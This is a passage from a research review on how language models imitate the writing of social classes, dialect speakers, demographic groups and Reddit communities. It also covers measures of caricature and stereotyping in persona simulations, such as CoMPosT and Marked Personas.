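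The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. It asked the model to complete a "caption for a YouTube video", and a caption can mean either a transcript or a short written description. A model that wrote a description would have produced the wrong kind of text, with informality markers that were off for reasons unrelated to class. The outside check on the groups also failed for YouTube, so these results are weaker evidence than those from Reddit. They do show that Reddit is not the only website where models get the direction right for some features and wrong for others.

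### Longer openings and the better fit to upper-class style

Twenty-five words may be too few to reveal a style, so Bassignana and colleagues also varied the length of the opening. They took Reddit posts of at least 100 words and gave Gemma the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 words, with either the plain prompt or the prompt with the label. To measure the fit, they divided the model's rate for each feature by the human rate, took the absolute value of the logarithm, and averaged over all features except those about length. A perfect match scores 0, and using a feature twice as often as people do scores the same as using it half as often.

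The score changed only slightly as the openings got longer, and mainly when the prompt included the label. With 80-word openings, the completions were closer to the real posts for the upper group than for the lower one. Bassignana and colleagues call this test preliminary and describe the result as a latent tendency, but they conclude overall that models "tend to emulate the style of upper SES more effectively", which is a broad claim to base on one model at one of four opening lengths.

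Even if the difference is real, Gemma may not be adapting better to upper-status writers. In an invented example, people in the lower group use 12 pronouns per 100 words, people in the upper group use 10, and a model uses 8 for everyone. The score is ln(12/8) ≈ 0.41 for the lower group and ln(10/8) ≈ 0.22 for the upper group. By this measure, the model fits the upper group nearly twice as well, even though it has not adapted to either group.

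Other research also suggests that models default to formal prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a language model had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and 14 percent more nouns. Models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent even when asked for minimal edits. The real upper-status posts on Reddit also have fewer pronouns than the lower-status ones, so a model with a formal default would start closer to them. But this should give the upper group an advantage at every opening length, and Bassignana and colleagues report one only at 80 words. Either something besides a formal default also affects the results, or the difference at 80 words is partly noise.

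A baseline for how much human writing varies would help to decide. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides each difference between a model and people by the typical difference between two consecutive chunks of human text. If a person's writing varies a lot between passages, a model's completion can differ from the original by that much and still be a good imitation. The context test has no such baseline. Some of its comparisons also use very little text, since a 100-word post leaves only 20 words after an 80-word opening.

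Models can learn from a person's writing, even though longer openings have only a small effect. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models, including Gemma 3 27B, on more than 400 everyday authors. They gave each model a summary of what to write, either alone or with five texts by the author, which for Reddit came to well over a thousand words. They then used programs trained to judge whether two texts have the same author. These programs judged Gemma's Reddit texts to be by the imitated author 49 percent of the time without the samples and 56 percent with them. For emails, the figure rose from 85 to 96 percent.

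Wang, Tripto and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten with three of the models and found that more samples added little. Also giving the models the first words of the target text, up to 50, raised the average for Reddit from 68 to 73 percent but lowered it for emails and blogs. So a model can pick up some of a person's style from their writing, though much less from informal writing than one might hope. The study looked at individual writers and did not sort them by class. Going from 20 to 80 words may be too small a step to show a similar gain.

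### Class or subject matter

Forums differ in what people go there to do as well as in who goes there. Both purpose and topic can affect the features that Bassignana and colleagues measure. They overstate their case when they argue that these features describe the structure of language and so "are not affected by semantic variation", meaning differences in topic. In *A multivariate register perspective on Reddit*, Frenken (2025) compared threads from 33 Reddit communities on 42 grammatical features and found overlapping clusters that reflected the communities' purposes and settings. Someone asking how to pay the rent will use "I" and "my" more than someone discussing a recording of an opera, whatever either earns. Words about cheap meals are also more concrete than words about literature.

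Studies that establish class in other ways suggest which differences depend on topic. When Flekova and colleagues predicted Twitter users' incomes from one feature at a time, pronouns worked fairly well, with a correlation of up to 0.30 between predicted and estimated income. Average word length reached 0.14 and determiners only 0.07. So the pronoun gap on Reddit probably has something to do with class, while the determiner gap may largely reflect topic. This is a rough guide, because Twitter is a different medium and income is only one part of SES.

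In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 residents of Britain and the United States to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and collected 6,482 prompts they had written to chatbots. Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower class and 18.4 in the upper, and the lower class used slightly more concrete words (2.66 against 2.57 on a five-point scale). Both differences are in the same direction as those on Reddit. Variety of vocabulary did not differ reliably, although the researchers suspect that prompts are too narrow a kind of text to show a difference.

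Topic could also explain some of the class differences in *The AI Gap*, because the classes asked for different things. When asking about finance, people in the lower class asked how to reduce debt and people in the upper class asked how long to invest. The survey makes it more likely that the Reddit differences in length and concreteness would remain if researchers sorted writers by self-reported class, but it does not show that poorer people would write more concretely about the same subject.

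If topic explains the human gap, the experiment is weaker evidence about how social classes write. It is still evidence about the models, because their completions should resemble the real posts whatever made those posts differ. Topic also makes the results without the label look better than they should. A model given an opening about an overdue bill could produce many pronouns just by staying on the subject, without any sensitivity to class.

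The effect of the label is much harder to attribute to topic, because the researchers added the label without changing the openings. The label may have led a model to change the subject, for instance by bringing a money problem into a post about shoes, and this may have changed the pronouns. The exaggeration would still be real, and the change of subject would explain how the label produced it.

### The missing fourth prompt

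Two additions to a plain prompt make four possible combinations, and Bassignana and colleagues tested three of them.

| | No group label | Group label |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | First prompt | Not tested |
| Style instruction | Second prompt | Third prompt |

No prompt in the experiment named a social class without also asking for the writer's style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the class label from that of the two requests together. Comparing the second and third prompts shows only what the label adds when the prompt already asks for the writer's style. A model might treat the combined prompt as a request to write in the style of a class, in which case the style instruction would help cause the exaggeration even though it does almost nothing by itself. It is equally possible that the style instruction keeps the model closer to the text, and that the model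 would exaggerate more if given only the label.

The label also always matched the forum, so the models were never told that a post from r/povertyfinance had an upper-class author. Swapping the labels would show whether a model follows the label or the text. A neutral phrase such as "written by a Reddit user" would be another useful control, since any mention of an author might change the output a little.

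Two other limits matter less than they might seem to. One completion per prompt is weak evidence of how a model would continue a particular post, because another attempt might look quite different. But the main results are averages over more than 1,600 posts, so these random differences largely cancel out. The study also leaves out the middle class. In *The AI Gap*, middle-class people's prompts fell between those of the other two groups in both length (22.3 words) and concreteness (2.63), so class differences in language may be a matter of degree. Labels for only the two ends of the scale cannot show whether models would reproduce that gradation.

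The finding about the style instruction applies to the wording, short openings and four models that the researchers tested, and they acknowledge that a more detailed request might do better. The finding that a class label can exaggerate differences is secure for word length and likely for pronouns, as is the finding that it can reverse them, at least for two of the models. The claim that models imitate upper-class style better is tentative.

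It is also unclear whether the label makes completions less accurate overall. On features where a model had understated the gap between the groups' real posts, such as concreteness, a wider gap may be more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to measure how far the completions are from the real posts on each feature, with and without the label.

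## Imitating dialects, demographic groups and online communities

The social classes in the Reddit experiment wrote almost alike on average, but dialects have easily identifiable differences. For example, "He be doing too much" is grammatical in African American English and means that he always does too much. Standard American English has no such construction. Researchers can count sentences like this in a model's output, and speakers of the dialect can tell when a model gets them wrong.

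### Replying to a message in dialect

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and in the model's replies. Replies to standard American messages had 78 percent as many of these features as the messages did, and replies to standard British ones had 72 percent. The figure was 16 percent for Indian English and 2 percent for Jamaican English. Most of the features that the replies kept were vocabulary, such as "nyama choma" (grilled meat), which the model repeated from a Kenyan letter.

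The researchers had not yet asked for an imitation, so these figures describe only the model's default. They then told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style and tone of the message, a style instruction that names no dialect. Speakers of each variety rated 879 replies on five-point scales, including GPT-3.5 replies written without that instruction.

Speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated the plain replies 19 percent more stereotyping, 15 percent more condescending and 9 percent worse at understanding the message than speakers of the two standard varieties did. Different people rated each variety, so part of this gap may come from some groups judging more strictly than others. The effect of the style instruction is easier to trust, because the same raters saw replies with and without it. Across all ten varieties, the instruction raised GPT-3.5's stereotyping rating by 9 percent and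 lowered its comprehension rating by 6 percent, with no significant change in condescension. With the same instruction, GPT-4 scored 10 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension, but also 18 percent higher on stereotyping.

A style instruction changed very little in the class experiment, where the model continued the author's own text. Here the model answered as someone else, and a stranger who answers in your dialect can seem to be making fun of it. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". But dialect can't fully explain GPT-4's higher stereotyping rating, because the increase from GPT-3.5 was 39 percent for the standard varieties and only 14 percent for the others. Fleisig and colleagues also collected no GPT-4 replies without the style instruction, so the higher rating could come from the model, the instruction or both.

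### African American English, counted and judged

Counting dialect features can show whether a model uses too much dialect or too little, which ratings of stereotyping do not show. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) counted seven grammatical features in life-story interviews and tweets written by three models from 2024. It compared these with 272 interviews with native speakers and about 110,000 tweets likely to contain the dialect. For three of the features, the table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contain each one. One of the three is the double negative, as in "I don't never have no problems".

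| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Double negatives, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Double negatives, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Be" for habits, interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| "Be" for habits, tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

Standard American English has almost none of these features, so a model that uses one less often than real speakers do also shrinks the gap between the dialects, while using it more often exaggerates the gap. In its interviews, Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers but double negatives little more than a third as often. Its sentences were about 13 percent longer, which gave each one more room for an "ain't", but after correcting for length, its rate would still be about 2.6 times the human one.

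The wording of the prompt probably explains part of the shortfall in the interviews. The interview prompt described a person ("an African American {gender} from {city}") without mentioning dialect, while the tweet prompt explicitly specified African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o mini used almost no "ain't" in the interviews but 116 per 10,000 sentences in the tweets. Many Black Americans switch to standard English in formal settings, so the model's interviewees may be believable even though they speak differently from the people in the recordings.

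The content of the invented interviews was less believable. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and repeatedly found absent fathers, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out. A model can therefore use very little of a dialect's grammar and still stereotype its speakers' lives.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) relied on the judgment of 228 Black Americans instead of counting features of African American English. The raters read continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing which ones a model had written. The researchers had told the models, including GPT-4o mini, to write in the dialect and had given them two to five real examples. Raters scored how far they agreed that a text contained features of the dialect, from −2 to 2. Real interview speech scored 0.18, and GPT-4o mini's continuations scored 1.18. Real tweets scored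 −0.57, and GPT-4o mini's continuations scored 0.99.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' dialect was about as authentic as that in the transcripts. If real speech has the right amount of dialect, their scores suggest that the models exaggerated it, and they acknowledge that some speakers might find the output excessive. Few raters seem to have taken offence. On average, they disagreed that the text mocked Black speech, except for Llama 3's tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

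GPT-4o mini used too little dialect by Dunlap and McCoy's count of grammatical features in interviews, but too much according to Sandoval and colleagues' raters. The explicit request and the examples may explain some of the difference. The raters could also respond to things the count leaves out, such as respelled words and stock phrases, which make a dialect obvious to a reader without using any of its grammar. One rater strongly agreed that a continuation by the model Mixtral, which began "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", sounded like mockery.

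*DialectLLM* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Models asked to write in a dialect scored higher on its vocabulary and spelling than on its grammar, but the scores came from other language models, which the researchers consider poor judges of dialect. Tests of whether a model understands a dialect can't settle the question because, as *DiaLLM* (2026) points out, they don't show whether the model can write it.

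### Ages, places, professions and politics

Most groups that people name in persona prompts have no grammar of their own. Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, compared how models and people write for 35 such groups, including Generation X, Parisians, nurses and libertarians. For each group, they took 1,000 comments from Reddit forums, such as r/GenX for Generation X. They then asked three models to comment on the same posts as a member of the group and to "stay true to the language styles of this role".

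A program described the style of every comment with attributes such as "the author uses a negative tone". Malik and colleagues sorted these attributes into eight broad styles, dropped "simple" because it dominated everywhere, and calculated what share each of the other seven had in a group's comments. They then measured how far a model's shares were from Reddit's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

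D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is a style's share on Reddit, Q is its share in the model's comments, and the sum runs over the seven styles. D is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. By this measure, Llama 3 70B was usually the closest to Reddit of the three models.

The divergence can be misleading when a model never uses a style, because Q is then 0 and the researchers have to replace it with a tiny number. About 1.07 of Llama's 1.12 score for conservatives comes from "inquiry", the style of asking questions, which has a 5 percent share on Reddit and none in Llama's comments. The other six styles contribute 0.05, which is close to a match. The shares are more informative, and the table shows some of them for political groups.

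| Style and group | Reddit | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, libertarians | 11% | 36% | 61% | 57% |
| Professional, centrists | 5% | 17% | 26% | 24% |
| Direct, liberals | 38% | 33% | 0% | 7% |
| Direct, socialists | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inquiry, progressives | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models made every political group sound more professional than it does on Reddit, and none gave any group a measurable share of inquiry. Because these errors occur for every group, they reflect the models' own style more than how the models represent particular groups.

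A style that a model overuses for everyone can also widen the gaps between groups. Libertarians have the largest share of the professional style on Reddit and centrists the smallest, with a gap of 6 percentage points. In the models, the gap between these two groups is 19 to 36 points. Every model raises both groups' shares but keeps the ratio about the same as on Reddit, where the libertarians' share is about twice the centrists'. The models therefore exaggerate the difference if it is measured by subtracting the shares, but not if it is measured by dividing them.

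Models can differ widely in the direct style. The gap between liberals and socialists is 23 points on Reddit, but Llama widened it to 33, GPT-3.5 shrank it to 7, and Mixtral removed it.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that forum users only roughly represent the groups being imitated. People who visit r/Paris may be tourists, and an engineer who posts in a forum for engineers probably has a question. A model might leave out such questions because it was imitating engineers in general rather than those who post in the forum.

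### How communities react to the news

That problem largely disappears when the group a model imitates is the forum itself. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether models can predict how 207 Reddit communities reacted to news about Covid in 2020. Their benchmark, Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation (CARE), contains 2,166 articles and 9,947 comments, with up to five of the most upvoted comments from each discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one comment per discussion under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the article, the second added the forum's name, and the third also included the forum's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step about the community's values.

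CARE classifies comments by tone, meaning what the writer is doing with the words, such as mocking, thanking or warning. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, and human checkers accepted 96.6 percent of a sample of its labels. The researchers sorted the resulting 362 tone words into 141 groups of near-synonyms, such as "sharp sarcasm", which contains "snarky" and "sarcastic". Each group belongs to a broader category, such as anger and hostility, and each category counts as a positive, negative or neutral attitude. A simulated comment matches in tone if any real comment in the same discussion has a tone from the same group.

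| Prompt | Attitude matched, Gemini 2.5 / 3.1 | Tone matched, Gemini 2.5 / 3.1 | Sarcastic comments, Gemini 2.5 / 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% / 59% | 41% / 36% | 38% / 36% |
| Forum name added | 62% / 63% | 40% / 42% | 31% / 29% |
| Name, description and reasoning | 60% / 62% | 37% / 38% | 23% / 23% |

About 23 percent of the real comments were sarcastic, and the fullest prompt reduced an excess of sarcasm to almost exactly that level. Yet both models matched the tone of individual discussions less often with this prompt than with the forum's name alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the prompt improved the overall amount of sarcasm but not the models' predictions of which news would provoke it.

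When the researchers averaged each community's reactions over all its articles, giving the models the forums' names did help them rank the communities by attitude more accurately, and it helped Gemini 3.1 the most. This is compatible with the weak results for single articles, since errors in individual comments partly cancel out in an average. But a correlation between rankings shows only that a model has the communities in roughly the right order, and it would be the same if the model doubled every difference between them.

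Wen and colleagues also looked at each community separately. Adding the community's name to the prompt improved Gemini 2.5's tone matches in 79 communities and worsened them in 85. Gemini 3.1's matches improved in 95 and worsened in 75. With the fullest prompt instead of the article-only one, Gemini 2.5's matches improved in 71 communities and worsened in 103, while Gemini 3.1's improved in 88 and worsened in 88.

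Wen and colleagues take these figures as evidence that such prompts help some communities and hurt others. But chance could produce much of this pattern, because each community's score rests on only about 11 simulated comments. If naming the community made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 75 would still occur about one time in seven. A split like 71 to 103 would occur only about one time in fifty, so the fullest prompt probably did make Gemini 2.5 worse overall. The results give good reason to doubt that naming a community reliably helps, but it would take repeated runs to show which communities it hurts.

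### Guessing how two groups' language differs

A model might be able to identify how one group's language differs from another's and still fail to reproduce the difference when it writes. *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser, 2025) provides some evidence on which differences models can identify. Its dataset contains 9.7 million Reddit posts by members of six groups: Black users, Jewish users, Catholics, teachers, construction workers, and a combined group of Hindus, Sikhs and Jains. Sorting the posts into 89 topics makes it possible to compare what two groups write about the same subject, whereas the class experiment did not control for topic.

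In the posts, each group's language varied with the subject. Black users used African American English terms in 3.16 percent of their posts about hip-hop and 0.33 percent of their posts about professional matters, compared with 2.00 and 0.23 percent for the other groups. The rate differed nearly tenfold between subjects and about one and a half times between groups. A model that used the hip-hop rate in every post when imitating a Black user would greatly overstate how often that person usually uses these terms, even though the rate is accurate for posts about hip-hop.

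Caplan and colleagues then had a language model produce more than 23,000 guesses of the form "this group uses these words more than that group when discussing this topic". The posts supported about 2,300 of them, or about one in ten. This is better than chance, since about 580 would have passed the statistical test if no guess were true. The researchers wanted a large pool of guesses to test a filter on and did not ask for the model's most confident ones, so this is a poor measure of the best a model could do. Some true guesses may also have failed because the words were rare.

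The better-supported guesses tended to be more obvious. One was that Catholics discussing healthcare use phrases such as "papal authority" and "church teachings" more than Black users do. A less predictable one was that Jewish users write about "early detection" and "preventative care" more than Catholics do. Only about a quarter of the supported guesses shown to raters surprised them. If a model draws on similar knowledge when it imitates a group, its imitation will include plenty of the group's best-known vocabulary but few of its subtler habits.

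### One author at a time

Samples of a person's writing should help a model more than a group label does, because they show how that person writes. In the study by Wang, Tripto and colleagues, five samples improved imitations of everyday authors, but the result depended heavily on the kind of writing. Programs that judge whether two texts have the same author were right about 91 percent of the time on real blog posts, but they attributed at most 21 percent of the models' blog imitations to the author being imitated.

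The choice of samples also had unexpected effects. Samples on the same topic as the target text lowered the share of imitations that the programs accepted from 95 to 81 percent for emails and from 68 to 53 percent for Reddit, possibly because samples on one topic show less of an author's range. When the samples were the same length as the target, a commercial detector classified 52 percent of the Reddit imitations as human writing, up from 11 percent. But another measure, which compares a text with profiles of all the authors, matched 57 percent of them to the right person, down from 72 percent.

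Other authorship tests have given conflicting results on how good the imitations are. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations did not fool established verification programs, while more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 78 percent of the time. An attack designed to fool a program may succeed without producing a good imitation, so the GPT-4o result is a better guide to what an ordinary prompt achieves.

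*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model write like a given social media user. Nine open models, most of them small, replied to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and the researchers used a classifier to test whether the replies could be told from human ones. They added one aid at a time, starting with a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies.

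The description made almost no difference, and for some models it made the replies slightly easier to detect. With the description, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Most of these descriptions were about individuals (on Bluesky, each "user" was a cluster of similar accounts), but they were much more detailed than "a user from a lower socioeconomic status", so a short label like that is unlikely to make replies more human either.

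Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular set of texts, helped several models that already had instruction tuning but made some of the others easier to detect. It may improve the content of a model's answers more than their style. For example, *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that training on Bluesky posts brought most models' answers closer to human opinions on average. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) found no improvement in role-play after training two small models on text labelled by personality, though the three language models that judged the results often disagreed.

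More human-sounding replies also tended to be further in meaning from what the user had written. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the median similarity for Reddit fell from 0.25 with the description alone to 0.20 with the best combination of aids. Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post and picked out the most human-sounding one and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. These were the same reply 5 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random picks. Low similarity does not make a reply implausible, because there are many reasonable ways to answer a post, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular person or community would say.

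### What models copy, overdo and miss

Models are best at copying vocabulary, spelling and the conventions of a website. When Pagan and colleagues gave models examples and earlier posts to work from, the models' hashtags and emojis on X were much less recognizable as machine-written. Gemini could also roughly identify which communities were more negative.

Language models often overdo features that readers associate with the group or setting, such as "ain't" in African American English or sarcasm on Reddit. They also add features of their own, including the professional tone that all three models gave to every political group. Models exaggerated the difference in word length between social classes, and word length became the clearest remaining sign that a text was machine-written after Pagan and colleagues applied their best combination of aids.

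Language models most often miss less conspicuous grammar, such as double negatives, and ordinary behaviour, such as asking a question. They are also poor at predicting when people will change how they write. These changes depend on the subject, the audience and the news of the day, so a label that identifies only the writer is little help in predicting them.

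## Caricature in simulated speakers

A caricature of a group is output that readers can recognise as the group's but that overstates the group's distinguishing traits. It works like a cartoon of a politician with an enormous nose. The politician's nose usually is large, so people recognise the politician by it even though the cartoon exaggerates its size.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, turned this idea into a score for simulated speakers. They took their two conditions, individuation and exaggeration, from David Perkins, who in 1975 defined a caricature as a symbol that "exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". Individuation means the portrayal sets its subject apart from others, and exaggeration means it overstates the features that do so.

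A caricature needs both exaggeration and individuation, meaning that the group can be told apart from others. Individuation alone is not enough, because real communities are often easy to tell apart. Programs can sort Reddit discussions by style, for example, even though the people in them are only writing as themselves. Exaggeration alone is not enough either, because it may be the same for every group. If a model makes liberals, centrists and socialists all sound too professional, the tone doesn't help a reader guess which group is speaking.

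A caricature must also keep the direction of a real difference. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer posts when imitating upper-status Reddit users, who actually write shorter ones, so this is a distortion rather than a caricature. An accurate generalisation keeps both the direction and the size of the difference. A stereotype is a belief that links a group to a trait or role, whereas a caricature is a particular portrayal of the group. A caricature may exaggerate a stereotype or reduce the group to a single theme that isn't a familiar stereotype.

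### How CoMPosT works

CoMPosT stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation. The main experiment used GPT-4, with an online forum as the context. In each prompt, a persona "posted the following comment on" a topic, and GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic.

Cheng and colleagues then collected two sets of comments for comparison. The default-persona simulation keeps the topic but replaces the group with "a person", which gives the model's ordinary comments on that topic. The default-topic simulation keeps the group but leaves out the topic, which gives the comments the model writes for that group by default.

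To test individuation, the researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of the comments to distinguish the group's comments on a topic from the default person's, and tested it on the rest. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the comments can't be a caricature and the test stops.

The test for exaggeration uses two sets of words. Persona words are significantly more common in the default-topic comments than in the default-persona ones, and topic words are the reverse. For a nonbinary person discussing how to dress for a funeral, the persona words included "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic words included "deceased", "colors" and "wearing". Each word is represented by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from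 the average of the persona words gives a direction, called a semantic axis, that runs from the topic to the persona.

The last step measures how closely each comment's embedding points along this axis, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers average this over the comments and rescale it:

score = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c is the average for the group's comments on the topic, c₀ is the average for the default person's comments on it, and c₁ is the average for the group's comments with no topic. If c₀ is −0.2, c₁ is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, so the group's comments on the topic are halfway between the default person's comments on it and the group's comments with no topic.

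The nonbinary persona's comments illustrate a high score. On the topic of computers and electronics, they were mostly about identity, while the default person's were about the electronics. Its responses to a question about reading guitar music were also mostly about identity. One praised learning the guitar as a way to "express myself in a way that transcends the limits of gender". The response from the persona of a man said that a guide to reading music had been helpful.

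### What GPT-4 caricatured in 2023

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 groups defined by race, gender, age or politics, along with the default person. They used 60 forum topics, half of them broad, such as "health", and half specific. They also simulated interviews using 30 questions from Pew surveys.

Almost every simulation passed the individuation test. On the forum, average accuracy was at least 65 percent, and men and women were the hardest to tell from the default person. In the interviews, the average was above 95 percent for every group, partly because GPT-4's answers varied less there. The researchers therefore ranked groups and topics by the exaggeration score alone.

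Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores on the forum. The top five in the interviews were the same, except that an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. These scores are only relatively high, since the lowest average among the simulations that the researchers counted as highly exaggerated was 0.23, less than a quarter of the way from the topic to the persona.

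The topics with the highest scores were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. All are broad, and none is especially controversial. When the researchers narrowed "health" in five steps, ending with questions such as how far social media harms mental health, the scores fell as the wording became more specific. A one-word topic gives a model little to write about, so it may rely on the only other detail in the prompt, the group.

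Women had low scores even though GPT-4 stereotyped them. When the prompt gave no topic, its typical comment for a woman was a glowing review of a vacuum cleaner. The score could fail to reflect this because of the words used to define its axis. In one example, about holidays and traditions, the words that represented women included "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction", so a comment could score high only if it sounded like a product review. Men's words in another example included "laptop" and "battery", so the score doesn't measure caricature for either group.

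### The measure on newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and few researchers have repeated the test on its successors. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people, reproduces the forum experiment, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4.

Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, applied both tests to accounts of 197 events between 2000 and 2025. For each event, one persona was directly affected, such as a survivor of a mine collapse in Afghanistan, and the other was at a distance, such as a government official. GPT-4o's accounts could be told from neutral ones with 92.3 percent accuracy for the directly affected personas and 94.9 percent for the distant ones. Across GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, average exaggeration scores were 0.46 to 0.50 for the directly affected personas and 0.38 to 0.40 for the distant ones.

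Lamia and colleagues conclude that models amplify identity more when they speak for people directly affected. But a survivor has more reason than an official to talk about what happened to them, so part of the gap may be accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that the score may mistake an elaborate style for exaggeration. Their figures can't show whether models have improved since 2023, because each model is scored on a scale between its own defaults, and because a mine survivor is a very different persona from "a Hispanic person".

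In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) studied what happens when such personas interact, without using the CoMPosT score. They built personas from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and placed them on a simulated Twitter-like site, using four models including GPT-5.4 mini. The full personas, which included each person's party, past vote, and the politicians and organisations they loved or hated, split into two camps with almost no ties between them. When the researchers removed those details but kept each person's ideology and main political concerns, the share of ties across party lines came close to that in real Twitter networks.

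The researchers suggest that salience may explain the result. A survey records a person's position on every question, whether or not they care about it, and a model may act on every position. This would also fit the nonbinary guitarist, whose gender came up whatever the subject. The real networks are only a rough match, because one consisted of people who followed politicians and the other of legislators. No version of the personas matched all the real-world benchmarks.

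### Words that mark a group

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used an earlier method based on vocabulary. It builds on the linguistic idea of markedness, which is that speakers label some categories and treat others as the default. American writers, for example, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write 2,700 self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

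They took White people and men as the defaults and calculated a z-score for every word:

z = (log-odds in the group's texts − log-odds in the default's texts) / standard error

The log-odds measure how common a word is, adjusted for its frequency in the whole collection so that rare words don't dominate. A word marks a group if its z-score is above 1.96. To mark Asian women, a word has to pass this test both against White personas and against men. CoMPosT uses the same calculation to choose the words for its axis.

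Many of the resulting words sound like compliments. "Strength" and "resilience" marked Black women, while "petite" and "delicate" marked Asian women. "Culture" or "heritage" marked several groups but not White people. The researchers argue that such praise is still harmful because it reduces people to their group and treats hardship as something Black women are naturally able to bear. The pattern also appeared in fiction, where stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, while the only words that marked stories about the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were "town" and "shop".

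Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky also compared the models' descriptions with human ones from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described both themselves and who they imagined being if they were of the other race. The models' descriptions contained a larger share of words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people than the human ones did. But GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list for White personas than for Black ones, because it called White men "tall" and "athletic" too. The models also avoided every insulting word on the list, such as "lazy" and "violent". Because a fixed list can miss how a model stereotypes a group, the researchers took the marked words from the texts themselves.

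Newer models still produce similar words. Lutz and colleagues applied the method to five open models and found that nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas had the most marked words. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worst, and the small OLMo 2 7B did best. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that every model tested often used words about struggle for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians.

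Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, added a human sample to the method. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day is like, and had three models answer the same questions while posing as people with the same demographics. The table shows some of the words that set each group apart from White people or White personas.

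| Group | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | strength, resilience, community, braids | resilience, community, Atlanta, jazz | skills, analytical, career, friendly |
| Asian | petite, silky, heritage, delicate | heritage, immigrant, parents, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime |
| Hispanic | vibrant, heritage, family, dancing | heritage, roots, abuela, salsa | technical, science, God, freedom |

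The newer models mention bodies less, perhaps because the questions were about daily life and values. They still often mention heritage and food, even when the prompt also gives an age, a job and a relationship status. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculated a "novelty" score, which they interpret as how much themes differ between racial groups. It was 0.31 to 0.45 for the models, depending on how much detail the prompt gave about the person, and 0.11 for people. The score compares the variety within a group with the variety in the whole collection, so, like η², it also rises when the members of a group become more alike.

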